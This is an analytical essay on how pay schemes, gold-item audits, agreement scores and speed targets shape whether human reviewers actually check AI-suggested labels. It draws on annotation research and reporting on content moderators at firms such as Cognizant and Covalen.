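The time a correction takes depends on the kind of error. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), people corrected a language model's markings of medical information in text. Marking a passage the model had missed took about as long as adjusting a badly marked one, while deleting a wrong marking took almost no time. A reviewer in a hurry would therefore delete wrong markings but not add the ones the model had missed.

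Omissions are also harder to notice, because nothing on the screen marks them. *Affordance2Action* (2026), a project that teaches robots which part of an object to use, had its reviewers count the regions the AI had missed. Reviewers who looked only at the proposed masks would not have seen these. If omissions are harder to see and slower to fix, they will make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

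When annotators can choose how to respond to an error, they often pick the quicker way. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), annotators could either mark the errors in a machine translation or rewrite it, and they chose marking for 61.9% of the sentences. Many said they marked wrong words because that took less effort than looking up replacements, but rewrote sentences that needed words added or reordered. They made more than twice as many word-level corrections when they rewrote as when they marked. Part of this difference may come from the tool, since annotators asked for a way to mark missing parts.

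Making corrections easier does less to persuade reviewers to look for errors. Correcting a preference label takes one click, from B to A. If corrections took no time, full checking in the example would earn $2.88 an hour instead of $2.63, still a fifth of what approving without reading earns. Huang and colleagues similarly found that cutting the cost of redoing a task by a fifth barely changed their results. Meta gave corrections to different people, so a verifier who rejected a mask did not have to redraw it but still had to find the error.

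### How long reviewers take and how often they change labels

The reviewer who approves everything unread is a hypothetical based on the arithmetic of per-item pay. Published data on how people review suggested labels come mostly from research projects, and in several of those projects, reviewers made many changes.

In *Affordance2Action*, reviewers took an average of 4.5 seconds per mask on 500 masks of single objects, accepting 76.6%, correcting 21.2% and rejecting 2.2%. On 500 masks from scenes with several objects, they took an average of 10.4 seconds and accepted 65.4%. Drawing a mask from scratch took about 90 seconds. The 4.5-second average is less than the time assumed in the example for approving an item unread, yet these reviewers changed or rejected nearly a quarter of the masks, so a vendor can't tell from a short average time alone that its reviewers are careless.

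Reviewers for *TAU-Bench* (2026), a dataset of unusual events in videos, accepted about 60% of the AI's captions and object outlines without correcting them. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), 35 crowdworkers earning $16 an hour checked an AI's judgments about the strength of legal evidence. They adjusted 229 of the 435 judgments, or 53%.

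People who gain nothing from speed may edit even more. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 university-affiliated volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos. They left 24.2% of the AI's suggested segments unchanged, moved the boundaries of 64.7% and relabeled 50.1%, with some segments both moved and relabeled. They still worked faster with the suggestions, taking 146 seconds per video instead of 190.

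These figures are weak evidence against the arithmetic, because frequent changes suggest that many of the labels were wrong or debatable. If the AI error rate in the example were 40%, catching each error would cost the reviewer 44 cents instead of $2.24. Checking is most worthwhile in projects like these. The figures also don't give a catch rate, because the number of wrong labels that reviewers approved is unknown.

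Reviewing gets faster as suggestions improve. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a project on medieval Latin grammar, the share of suggestions that the annotator changed fell from 54.3% to between 14% and 18% over nine rounds, and the time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50. Time fell by a factor of five, while changes fell by a factor of three or four. Either practice or lighter checking could explain the difference.

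Faster work is not always worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9. They did not spend noticeably longer on the tweets they agreed about than on the others. However, agreement is only a rough measure of quality, and these annotators were choosing labels themselves rather than checking AI-made ones.

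The best evidence that workers accept AI labels for reasons other than saving time comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in quotes from community conversations. On the main dataset, workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, perhaps because those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. Yet the overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them. The paper leaves open whether workers under a different pay scheme would approve suggestions faster. But since these workers adopted the AI's labels without saving any time, a vendor that abolished per-item pay could still find its reviewers agreeing with the AI too often.

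## Quality scores that a reviewer can pass by agreeing

Reviewers can earn more by approving AI-made labels without checking them. A vendor could offset this by tying pay, or access to work, to a quality score, but this helps only if reviewers who check the labels score higher than those who don't. When most of the labels are right, the two groups get similar results on common quality scores, and on some of these scores the reviewers who don't check do better.

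### Matching gold items

A gold item has a correct answer that the vendor already knows. The vendor mixes such items into the work and scores reviewers on the share they get right. Suppose the AI labels 95% of items correctly and the gold items are a fair sample of the work. A reviewer who approves everything unread scores 95%. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct labels. With f as the false-flag rate, the careful reviewer scores

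(1 − p)(1 − f) + pq = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 97.1%.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Score | Errors left in 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 95% | 500 |
| Careful | 80% | 2% | 97.1% | 290 |
| Careful but quick to flag | 80% | 5% | 94.25% | 575 |

Careful checking raises the score by 2.1 percentage points, or about one item in an audit of 50. If the vendor audits each reviewer on a separate random sample of 50, the careful reviewer will tie with or score below the other about 39% of the time. The vendor would need to audit about 1,350 items from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

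Strict targets don't solve this. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training, using guidance that didn't cover the range of AI answers they had to rate. In a 50-item audit, a 97% target allows one mistake. The careful reviewer in the example would fail it about 43% of the time, and the reviewer who never looks would pass about 28% of the time.

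If the careful reviewer's false flags rise to 5%, the score drops to 94.25%, below that of the reviewer who approves everything without looking. The two reviewers score the same at a false-flag rate of about 4.2%. This ranking is fair in one respect, because the batch does end up with more errors if every change goes straight into the data. But the careful reviewer also flags 875 of the 10,000 items, and 400 of those contain real errors. A second person can fix those 400 errors by rechecking only the flagged items, whereas the reviewer who approves everything leaves no flags to recheck.

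### Matching a senior auditor

Vendors can also have a senior colleague recheck some of a reviewer's work and score the reviewer on how often the two agree. The score then depends on how well the senior colleague catches errors, and a colleague who sees the AI's label may be inclined to accept it too.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect with five MIT students who had months of experience marking the grammatical structure of sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one student marked the structure from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that marks grammatical structure automatically. Each sentence therefore had three reference versions.

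The two parsers were about equally accurate against the human-made reference, at 82.3% and 82.1%. Each scored much higher, at 89.2% and 87.9%, against the reference that a student had made by correcting that parser's output. Each also scored two to three points higher against the reference made by correcting the other parser's output than against the human-made one. The students had to delete a mark beside each word to approve it, so they had not simply clicked through. The fifth student, who did not know where each version came from, preferred the human-made one in 57% to 64% of the disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of label, so the parsers were not usually right where the references differed.

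An auditor with the same tendency can reverse the ranking of reviewers. Suppose the auditor never changes a correct label but misses half of the AI's errors. The reviewer who approves everything matches the auditor on 97.5% of items, including the errors that both let through. The careful reviewer matches on only 95.6% if the reviewer and auditor find errors independently, and on 96.6% even if the reviewer catches every error that the auditor does. Each error that the reviewer catches and the auditor misses counts against the reviewer. If they find errors independently, the auditor has to catch about 74% of the errors before the careful reviewer ranks higher.

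Some projects count every label a reviewer approves as agreement. *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), a related project, measured agreement as the share of labels that an editor left unchanged. This was between 97% and 99% in the first round of editing and over 99% in the second. Trained people did the work, and the figures may well reflect its quality, but an editor who skimmed and missed errors would also have raised them.

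The auditor can also be an AI. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had students match phrases in car advertisements with features in the manufacturer's catalogue. A language model then redid all 5,440 records, and the researchers scored each annotator against its answers. They had planned to flag only annotators who did badly against both the model and their human peers, but too few records had two human annotators, and the rule flagged nobody. They then removed two annotators based only on the model's answers and replaced their 30 records with the model's. A manual review supported the decision, finding that both had misread the task, for instance by linking the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel.

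That worked because the model was good at judging this task and people checked its judgments. If a vendor audited reviewers with the same AI that made the labels, a reviewer who approved everything would score 100%, and every valid correction would count as a mistake.

### Agreement among reviewers who saw the same suggestion

When several people label the same item independently, agreement is good evidence that they are right, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion are not independent. Two reviewers who approve everything agree on 100% of items, while two careful reviewers with the rates in the example agree on only 94.7%, because each sometimes catches an error that the other misses or flags a correct label that the other approves.

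Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would expect by chance. The correction accounts for how common each label is but not for annotators seeing the same suggestions, so two people who copy the same list of varied labels get a perfect score.

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, asked two annotators to mark the part of speech of each word in English sentences, first from scratch and later by correcting an automatic tagger. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.947 from scratch and 0.983 with a tagger that was 96.4% accurate. Some of this gain came from better accuracy, as the weaker annotator improved from 94.1% to 97.1%. The stronger annotator stayed at about 98%, but that annotator's mistakes, which had been mostly random, now followed the tagger's pattern of errors, such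 as marking past participles as adjectives.

With labels from a tagger that was only 81.6% accurate, the stronger annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8%. Some of the new mistakes were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration, and both annotators said they had concentrated more when working from scratch. Agreement between the two annotators barely changed, at 0.944, so a manager who tracked only agreement would have missed the stronger annotator's drop in accuracy. Each comparison used just 25 sentences, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger test.

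Later studies of pre-annotation often relied on agreement anyway. Beck and colleagues cite two by Lingren and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, that used agreement to suggest high quality, and warn that agreement may overstate quality when the same pre-annotations have influenced all the annotators.

The most detailed evidence involving current kinds of AI comes from the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Its main dataset was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Five crowdworkers labeled each quote, choosing from 20 themes such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Some saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels, either as a line of text under the quote, as the same line with a note that it came from an AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

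Without suggestions, the labels that all five workers gave overlapped with GPT-4's by 8%. With the highlighted labels, the overlap was 38%. Because all five workers had seen the same suggestions in the second case, their unanimous labels are weaker evidence of reliable data than they would ordinarily be.

The suggestions also made the AI look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels using F1, a measure that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. When they repeated the test with Llama, Meta's open model, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A client who estimated the AI's error rate from labels reviewed this way would conclude that the AI needed much less checking than it did.

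The mix of labels changed too. Workers without suggestions applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest motive for getting vaccinated. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19, which tied it for second most common. A health department using the labels might have drawn different conclusions about what persuades people to get vaccinated.

The workers were not obviously careless. They got about 11.6% of the test questions wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, and those who saw suggestions mostly felt more confident about the task. Because the themes were open to interpretation, we can't tell from the experiment how many of the adopted labels were mistakes. Some workers may have learned from GPT-4's suggestions to apply the scheme better. Agreement would have risen whether the suggestions improved the labels or introduced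 mistakes, so it is poor evidence of quality.

Showing reviewers the same AI suggestions doesn't always inflate their agreement. For *Digital Registrar*, a 2026 project that extracts data from pathology reports, two pathologists corrected an AI's drafts and reached a kappa of 0.844. They then labeled 196 of the cases again without the drafts. Agreement stayed the same in 72 of 93 comparisons, improved in 14 and worsened in 7. The pathologists may have remembered some of the cases, but the result suggests that experts working on well-defined questions are less easily swayed than crowdworkers interpreting quotes.

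A vendor can avoid the problem by collecting each person's judgment before showing the AI's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, does this and still benefits from the AI afterwards. The labels its annotators applied at first were usually right, but for most attributes the annotators missed many cases, often around half. The model found some of these, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. But independent judgment takes longer, as it did in the small trial in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*.

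### Paying reviewers to agree

Paying reviewers by agreement score is attractive because the vendor doesn't need to know any correct answers. Economists and computer scientists call such schemes peer prediction. In the simplest version, a reviewer earns a reward when their answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague reads carefully, the reviewer's best way to match is to do the same.

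Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed how rewarding agreement can fail, using the example of students who grade one another's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, but anyone can see its length at a glance. If all the students grade by length, they agree and collect the reward with hardly any work.

Gao and colleagues studied rules that base pay only on people's reports and work without advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. They proved that for every such rule, there is a situation in which everyone does better by reporting information that takes less effort to get than by reporting their careful judgment. Suppose the easier information follows the same statistical pattern across people as their careful judgments do. Pay depends only on the reports, so people earn the same either way and save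 effort by reporting the easier information.

A suggested label is an especially convenient thing to coordinate on. Every reviewer sees it, copying it takes one click, and it is usually right. With the rates in the example, a reviewer would match a colleague this often:

| | Colleague checks carefully | Colleague approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks carefully | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| Reviewer approves everything | 94.1% | 100% |

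A reviewer who expects careful colleagues gains 0.6 percentage points by checking, which is probably too little to justify the time, while one who expects colleagues to approve everything loses 5.9 points by checking. This can happen without any conspiracy if reviewers guess that their colleagues are in a hurry.

The theorem doesn't prove that people always behave this way. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which participants paid by such rules answered truthfully, and another in which participants settled on uninformative answers.

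They also propose a simpler rule. The organizer compares a random share of the work with answers from a trusted evaluator and pays for matches there, while all other work earns a flat amount. Checking is worthwhile for a reviewer if

chance of an audit × extra audit reward from checking ≥ cost of checking.

Under this rule, a reviewer's reward no longer depends on what colleagues do. Gao and colleagues showed that the rule needs no more audits than any of the general peer-prediction rules they examined would need if combined with audits. Those peer-prediction rules reward reviewers for agreeing with careless colleagues, so the audits have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of reviewing carefully.

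The result has two limits for a vendor. Gao and colleagues were thinking of grades and points, so they counted audits but not the money paid out. The extra reward from checking is also small when the low-effort answer is usually right. They note that if it were always right, no amount of auditing would give anyone a reason to check.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, keep payment for agreement but remove the reward for copying an AI. They group the items by the AI's answer. Within each group, a worker gains a point for agreeing with another worker on the same item and loses one if their answer to one item matches the other worker's answer to a different item.

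If the AI suggested B for every preference pair in a set, two reviewers who approve everything answer B every time. They match as often across different items as on the same item, so they score zero. Two careful reviewers match on the same item 94.7% of the time but across different items only 88.9% of the time, because they tend to switch to A on the same items. Their average score is the difference, 5.8 points per 100 comparisons. Expressed as a fraction, the score is 2p(1 − p)(q − f)², where p is the share of AI suggestions that are wrong, q is the catch rate and f is the false-flag rate, so it depends on how far the catch rate exceeds the false-flag rate.

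Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human labels, one about toxic comments and one comparing chatbot answers. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. On the chatbot comparisons, the method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65% for plain agreement. In the worst tenth of the trials, plain agreement managed this at most 40% of the time, so it ranked cheaters above real workers more often than not.

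The method worked less well against people who form their own judgment and then blend it with the AI's, and Zhang and colleagues say that detecting this blending may require many verified answers. They also found that two answers from the same AI model stayed correlated even after accounting for a third. This correlation matters less for suggested labels, because the vendor knows which label the reviewer saw. But reviewers can still coordinate on other cues, such as always choosing the longer answer, and the vendor has to pay at least two people per item. The rule removes the reward for copying, but a careful reviewer whose colleagues all approve everything also scores zero.

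For written evaluations, *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a similar correction. A language model estimates how well one person's review predicts another's after accounting for a synopsis that everyone knows. The method's guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the model's predictions are accurate.

### Rejected work and the burden of proof

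A client or vendor may also judge reviewers by how much of their work it rejects. If it rechecks a random sample, the rejection rate is 100% minus the accuracy score and has the same weaknesses. If it mainly rechecks the labels that reviewers changed, approvals largely go unchecked. Out of 1,000 items in the example, the careful reviewer makes 40 valid corrections and raises 19 false flags, so they get 19 rejections, while the reviewer who approved everything, including 50 errors, gets none.

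Corrections can also require a justification that approvals do not, like the proof that the client wants from Accenture's technical writers. If giving a reason takes 30 seconds, the 60-second correction in the per-item example costs the reviewer 36 cents in lost earnings instead of 24.

Reviewers who lose a dispute may not learn why. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked their self-selected sample of US data workers whether employers clearly stated the metrics for staying in good standing. Only 14% said the metrics were completely clear, 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One person who had worked on several platforms described rejections without an explanation and asked, "How can you improve if you don't know that?" A worker at Digitive never got a clear answer about what the company was measuring or what it used the figures for.

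A former Outlier worker with business expertise described being marked down by someone without it. The worker could appeal, but managers often preferred to avoid the work of a proper review. The managers called it "a numbers game" and advised workers to raise their average by completing more good tasks. For someone checking AI labels, the quickest way to follow that advice is to stop making corrections that others might dispute. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, an appeal that takes ten unpaid minutes also costs the worker $2.50, usually far more than the disputed label was worth.

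Sometimes the instructions are at fault. An AI fact-checker in Florida complained that they had been revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of the bad work. That is only one worker's impression, but revisions can also make quality scores inaccurate. If the vendor does not update its gold answers when the rules change, reviewers who follow the new rules will be marked wrong.

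Krista Pawloski, the MTurk worker, said that platforms reveal little about suspensions in order to stop scammers, but argued that honest workers deserve to know why they are losing their livelihood. A vendor could keep its gold items secret and still tell a reviewer which instruction a rejected label broke.

Research projects often settle disagreements by giving them to a third person. For *Digital Registrar*, a senior pathologist decided between the two annotators, and a statistical check found no systematic bias toward either. The judges in the study by Berzak and colleagues saw the competing answers in random order and were not told where each came from. A vendor could handle appeals the same way. If the person deciding did not know which label came from the AI, that label would need as much justification as the reviewer's correction.

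### Reporting the catch rate and the false-flag rate separately

The two reviewers who were 2.1 points apart on the gold items have catch rates of 0% and 80%. If the vendor scores them on 20 items with wrong suggestions, the careful reviewer will correct about 16, and the one who approves everything will correct none.

The vendor also has to report the false-flag rate, or reviewers could reach a perfect catch rate by marking every label as wrong. A vendor that combines the two rates into one accuracy figure might favor a rule that makes reviewers worse at catching errors. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right value whenever they marked the AI's value as wrong. These participants missed more errors than the others but raised fewer false flags. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% versus 66%, although the difference disappeared once the researchers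 adjusted for participants' characteristics.

The catch rate is harder to measure because wrong suggestions are scarce. When the AI is right 95% of the time, a random audit of 50 items contains only two or three errors, and the vendor would have to audit about 400 to find 20. The vendor can audit fewer items by choosing gold items that the AI is known to get wrong, or by planting errors.

Catch rates also depend on the kind of error. In the study by Beck and colleagues, participants corrected 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the task's rules. A vendor that tests its reviewers mainly on typing mistakes could report an 80% catch rate while its reviewers miss most of the serious errors.

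## What content moderation shows about speed and accuracy targets

Content moderators decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. Platforms such as Facebook and TikTok buy much of this work from vendors, which judge moderators by how fast they work and how often an auditor agrees with their decisions. Reporters were describing these targets in detail by 2019, so their effects have been documented for longer in moderation than in the review of AI-made labels. Moderators' work has also become more like that of annotators who check AI-made labels, because software now often flags a post before a moderator sees it.

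### How Cognizant scored its moderators

Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019) gives the most detailed account of an accuracy score. It draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of the vendor Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 people moderated content for Facebook. They earned $15 an hour, so working faster did not directly raise their pay.

A moderator Newton calls Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day. He had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s. He had to decide whether each post broke the rules and, if so, which rule. If he rightly removed a post but gave the wrong reason, the decision counted against him.

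Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random for an audit. A quality assurance worker (QA) judged those posts again. The QA also worked for Cognizant and earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel. Full-time Facebook employees then audited some of the QA's decisions, so the QA, like Miguel, had to match an auditor's judgment.

Facebook called the resulting figure "accuracy" and set a target of 95%. Cognizant as a whole never stayed at that level for long. Its score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and was about 92% when Newton was writing.

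A moderator whose score fell below 95% risked losing the job, and three errors in an audit of 55 decisions were enough to put the score below that. If Cognizant calculated the score weekly, a moderator who agreed with the auditor on 95% of posts in the long run would still miss the target in about half the weeks.

### Targets after 2019

In June 2019, Newton published a second investigation, into Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida. Many workers there could not meet the accuracy target, according to SiliconANGLE's summary, *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019). That November, Cognizant announced that it would leave the content moderation business, saying the work was "not in line with our strategic vision", according to Newton's report on the decision (2019). Facebook's moderators elsewhere continued to work under similar rules. In 2021, former moderators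 told The National that they had judged posts against hundreds of criteria.

The best recent evidence on how targets affect decisions comes from India. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators there for *To let content be or not be* (2025) and used screen sharing to watch some of them work. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports the workloads the researchers found. The labor rights group Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* summarizes the figures from Equidem's report.

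| Moderators | Reported | Workload | Accuracy target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant, Phoenix | 2019 | Up to 400 posts a day, under 30 seconds each | 95% | Newton |
| Cognizant, Tampa | 2019 | – | 98% | SiliconANGLE |
| Former Facebook moderators | 2021 | Up to 1,000 posts a shift | 98% | The National |
| India | 2025 | About 1,500 items in eight hours, 15 to 20 seconds each | At least 95% | University of Queensland and Chatterjee and colleagues |
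| Colombia and Kenya | 2025 | 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, 7 to 12 seconds each | – | Altiorem |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the sites and platforms differ and workers reported most of the figures. In the last row, even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, well short of a full shift, so the short times may apply only to particular queues. Still, the Indian moderators interviewed for the 2025 study faced the same 95% target as Miguel, with less time per post.

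Some vendors now tie much of a moderator's income to these figures. One worker in Ghana told Equidem that a bonus made up 72% of his total income. An hourly or monthly wage does little to protect moderators from speed pressure when so much of their income depends on meeting targets.

AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes a similar system at a large American outsourcing firm in Nairobi. Lawrence, one of its workers, said that staff had to process more tasks per hour while meeting higher accuracy thresholds. The resulting scores affected their bonuses, schedules and contract renewals. Lawrence also spent months "on the bench", a status in which the firm stopped paying workers but expected them to remain available.

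### Guessing the auditor's answer

A moderator who wants a good score has to predict what the auditor will decide. The written rules are often enough to do this, but at Cognizant they changed so frequently that even a conscientious moderator could not always tell which version the auditor would use.

Facebook had public guidelines, a longer internal version and a 15,000-word document called "Known Questions". It also issued guidance almost daily on Workplace, its internal social network, where an algorithm could show posts out of order. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed. After the mass shooting in Las Vegas in 2017, managers told moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Diana, a former moderator, complained that the confusion was "messing up our numbers".

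During events like this, moderators also tried to agree among themselves on what to do. Sometimes they settled on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk around the floor correcting them. Talking to colleagues is a sensible way to learn an unclear rule, but it can also lead several people to agree on the same mistake.

A moderator who guesses the auditor's answer is hard to distinguish from one who follows the policy faithfully. Miguel applied rules that often made no sense to him, which was what Facebook wanted. The difference between guessing and following the policy matters only when the auditor is wrong. Miguel said that if he and the auditor both left up an obvious offer to sell heroin, the decision counted as correct. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he said, and he called the number fake.

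His example shows how the score could hide an error, but not how often it did. Facebook's audit of the QAs would have caught some of these shared mistakes. The mistakes it missed would have raised the score, just as errors in an annotation job do when a reviewer and a senior auditor both let them through.

### Arguing over marks

The evidence that moderators disputed their marks is stronger. They could appeal a mark to the QA, and they called a successful appeal "getting the point back". With 55 decisions in the sample, one successful appeal raised the score by almost two percentage points, enough to lift someone with three errors back over the target. Newton notes that moderators therefore had good reason to appeal every time. Cognizant later made this harder by requiring a "subject matter expert", another contractor paid a dollar more an hour, to approve each appeal first.

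Cognizant banned moderators from lobbying QAs in person, but two former QAs said it happened regularly. One of them, Randy, sometimes found moderators waiting by his car after work. Five or six times in a year, someone tried to intimidate him into changing a mark, and he began bringing a gun to work. Cognizant said this violated its policy and that it would have intervened had it known.

If even a few QAs gave in, the scores partly measured how hard moderators pushed. QAs who feared a confrontation also had a reason to avoid one by accepting doubtful decisions, and an accuracy figure doesn't show either effect.

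Formal appeals were not reliable either. Moderators who had lost too many points could take their appeals to Facebook, but they told Newton that their employer sometimes fired people before Facebook had worked through its backlog. A careful worker could therefore be fired before the appeal was decided.

### Avoiding slow and unusual decisions

Moderators had reasons to avoid cases that needed discussion. At Cognizant, Miguel could raise his hand and ask an expert, but that took time and lowered his count. Every moderator Newton asked said that managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. Staff sometimes made up their own rules instead. When the published rules did not cover a certain kind of violent sexual image, a team leader invented a physical test for deciding which ones could stay.

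*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), a study of moderators in India, describes a case in which the right decision took longer than the wrong one. A 28-year-old who moderated audio for an Indian platform could remove a post or end a live stream in two steps, but "de-ranking" a post, which makes it less visible, took four. "Would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time," she said. She skipped posts flagged for de-ranking, so some impersonations stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

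On some platforms, moderators saved time in the opposite way. Chatterjee told the University of Queensland that they were more likely to remove a post than de-rank it because removal took fewer steps. Choosing the quicker action therefore left some harmful posts fully visible and took down others that should only have become harder to find. A vendor that checked only for missed violations would not have found the unnecessary removals.

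Moderators also reduced long guidelines to short lists of clear-cut violations. These lists save time, and auditors are unlikely to dispute clear-cut cases, so the speed and accuracy targets both encourage them. But the Indian evidence points mainly to time pressure. It doesn't separate the effect of the accuracy score from that of the workload, and a sample of 16 is too small to show how common these habits are.

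Chatterjee and colleagues recommend giving moderators a rulebook they can consult quickly, sorting posts by type of violation, and making each kind of action take a similar number of steps. Making the number of steps similar would remove one reason to choose the wrong action, even if the target stayed the same.

### When software flags the post first

In India, moderators review posts that an algorithm or a user has flagged, and some can see what triggered the software's flag. One tool highlighted suspicious words in yellow. A moderator using it was supposed to decide whether, for example, an offensive word was part of a harmless joke. But her supervisor told her to make sure that "none of the highlighted yellow words remained on the profile", and the researchers watched her delete flagged words without considering the context.

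A bonus for catching wrong flags would not have helped this moderator much, because she would have had to disobey her supervisor to earn it. The software could also make it hard to disagree with a flag. Chatterjee and colleagues found that automated tools often separate a post from the conversation around it, so a moderator may have no evidence that the flag is wrong.

Automated scoring gave moderators in Nairobi another reason to agree with a machine. Vivian, one of the moderators, told AlgorithmWatch that "disagreements with automated quality assessments" could affect bonuses, shift schedules and job security. It isn't clear whether the system that scored her also flagged the posts. If it did, it would have counted her valid corrections as mistakes.

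Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, said software made his work harder during the war there. The software began flagging very ambiguous posts, some of which could have been either hate speech or news reporting, but still required an immediate yes-or-no decision. His scores and bonus suffered.

Moderators' accuracy scores could fall wherever software takes over the easy decisions. Suppose a moderator agrees with the auditor on 99% of easy posts and 79% of hard ones. If four-fifths of the posts are easy, the moderator scores 95%. If software then handles all the easy posts, the same moderator scores 79% without having become any less skilled. A platform that automates its easy posts has to lower the accuracy target and allow more time per post, or it will penalize moderators because their remaining posts are harder.

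Meta and TikTok are shifting more content moderation to AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had used AI for years to find spam and abusive posts and had recently begun testing tools based on large language models. It planned to use fewer outside moderators and have AI both detect and remove posts. Dan Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) reports that TikTok is cutting teams in Europe while relying more on AI and moving some moderation work elsewhere.

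When software removes a post automatically, no moderator reviews the decision first, so people can catch its mistakes only through audits and appeals.

### What overturns and appeals reveal

The overturn rate is the share of automated decisions that human moderators reverse. A low rate could mean that the software works well or that moderators are not checking its decisions.

Suppose software flags 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and moderators reverse 40 of the flags. If all 40 reversals were correct, the moderators caught 40% of the wrong flags. If 20 of the reversals cleared posts that did break the rules, they caught only 20%. The overturn rate is 4% in both cases, so the platform has to check a sample of both upheld and reversed flags to tell them apart.

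Users who appeal provide further evidence, and they have a stake in the outcome. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to let users contest removals and bars them from settling these complaints by automated means alone. The platforms must also publish how many decisions they reverse after complaints and indicators of their automated tools' accuracy.

Reversal figures give only a rough idea of how often platforms wrongly remove posts. If a platform removes 10,000 posts, receives 500 appeals and restores 200 posts, it reverses 40% of the appealed decisions but only 2% of all removals. The true share of wrongful removals is probably between the two, because people whose posts were wrongly removed have more reason to appeal than others, but many of them won't bother. The figures also exclude harmful posts that the platform left up, because the people who posted them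 have no reason to complain.

An appeal can expose a machine's mistake. In one early case, a user in Brazil posted pictures of breasts on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer, and an automated system removed them under the platform's adult nudity rules. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, overturned the removal, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's 'high error rate' concerns oversight body*. The Board takes very few cases and chooses them for their importance, so the share it reverses doesn't measure Meta's overall error rate.

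A vendor's number of errors also depends on how posts reach its moderators. TikTok told an Irish parliamentary committee in February 2026 that 99.5% of the content on its platform is "good, positive and educational", as The Irish Times' *Social media groups cannot catch all harmful posts, TikTok tells Oireachtas committee* (2026) reports. If so, a moderator who approved randomly selected posts without looking would be right 199 times out of 200. A far larger share of the posts in a flagged queue break the rules, and the easy way to agree with the software there is to remove them.

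### The Covalen dispute

Content moderation and AI training are now closely connected. Covalen, a vendor in Dublin, does both for Meta. In 2021, Isabella Plunkett, a moderator there, told an Irish parliamentary committee that her job was to "train the algorithm". RTÉ reported that she believed social media companies hoped to do without human moderators one day.

In November 2025, Covalen put more than 400 jobs at risk. RTÉ later reported that about 300 people eventually lost theirs. The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of 'bargain basement' consultation on redundancies* (2026) reports that many of those affected did annotation work, and that those Covalen moved to other roles were said to be mainly staff with long service or sought-after European languages.

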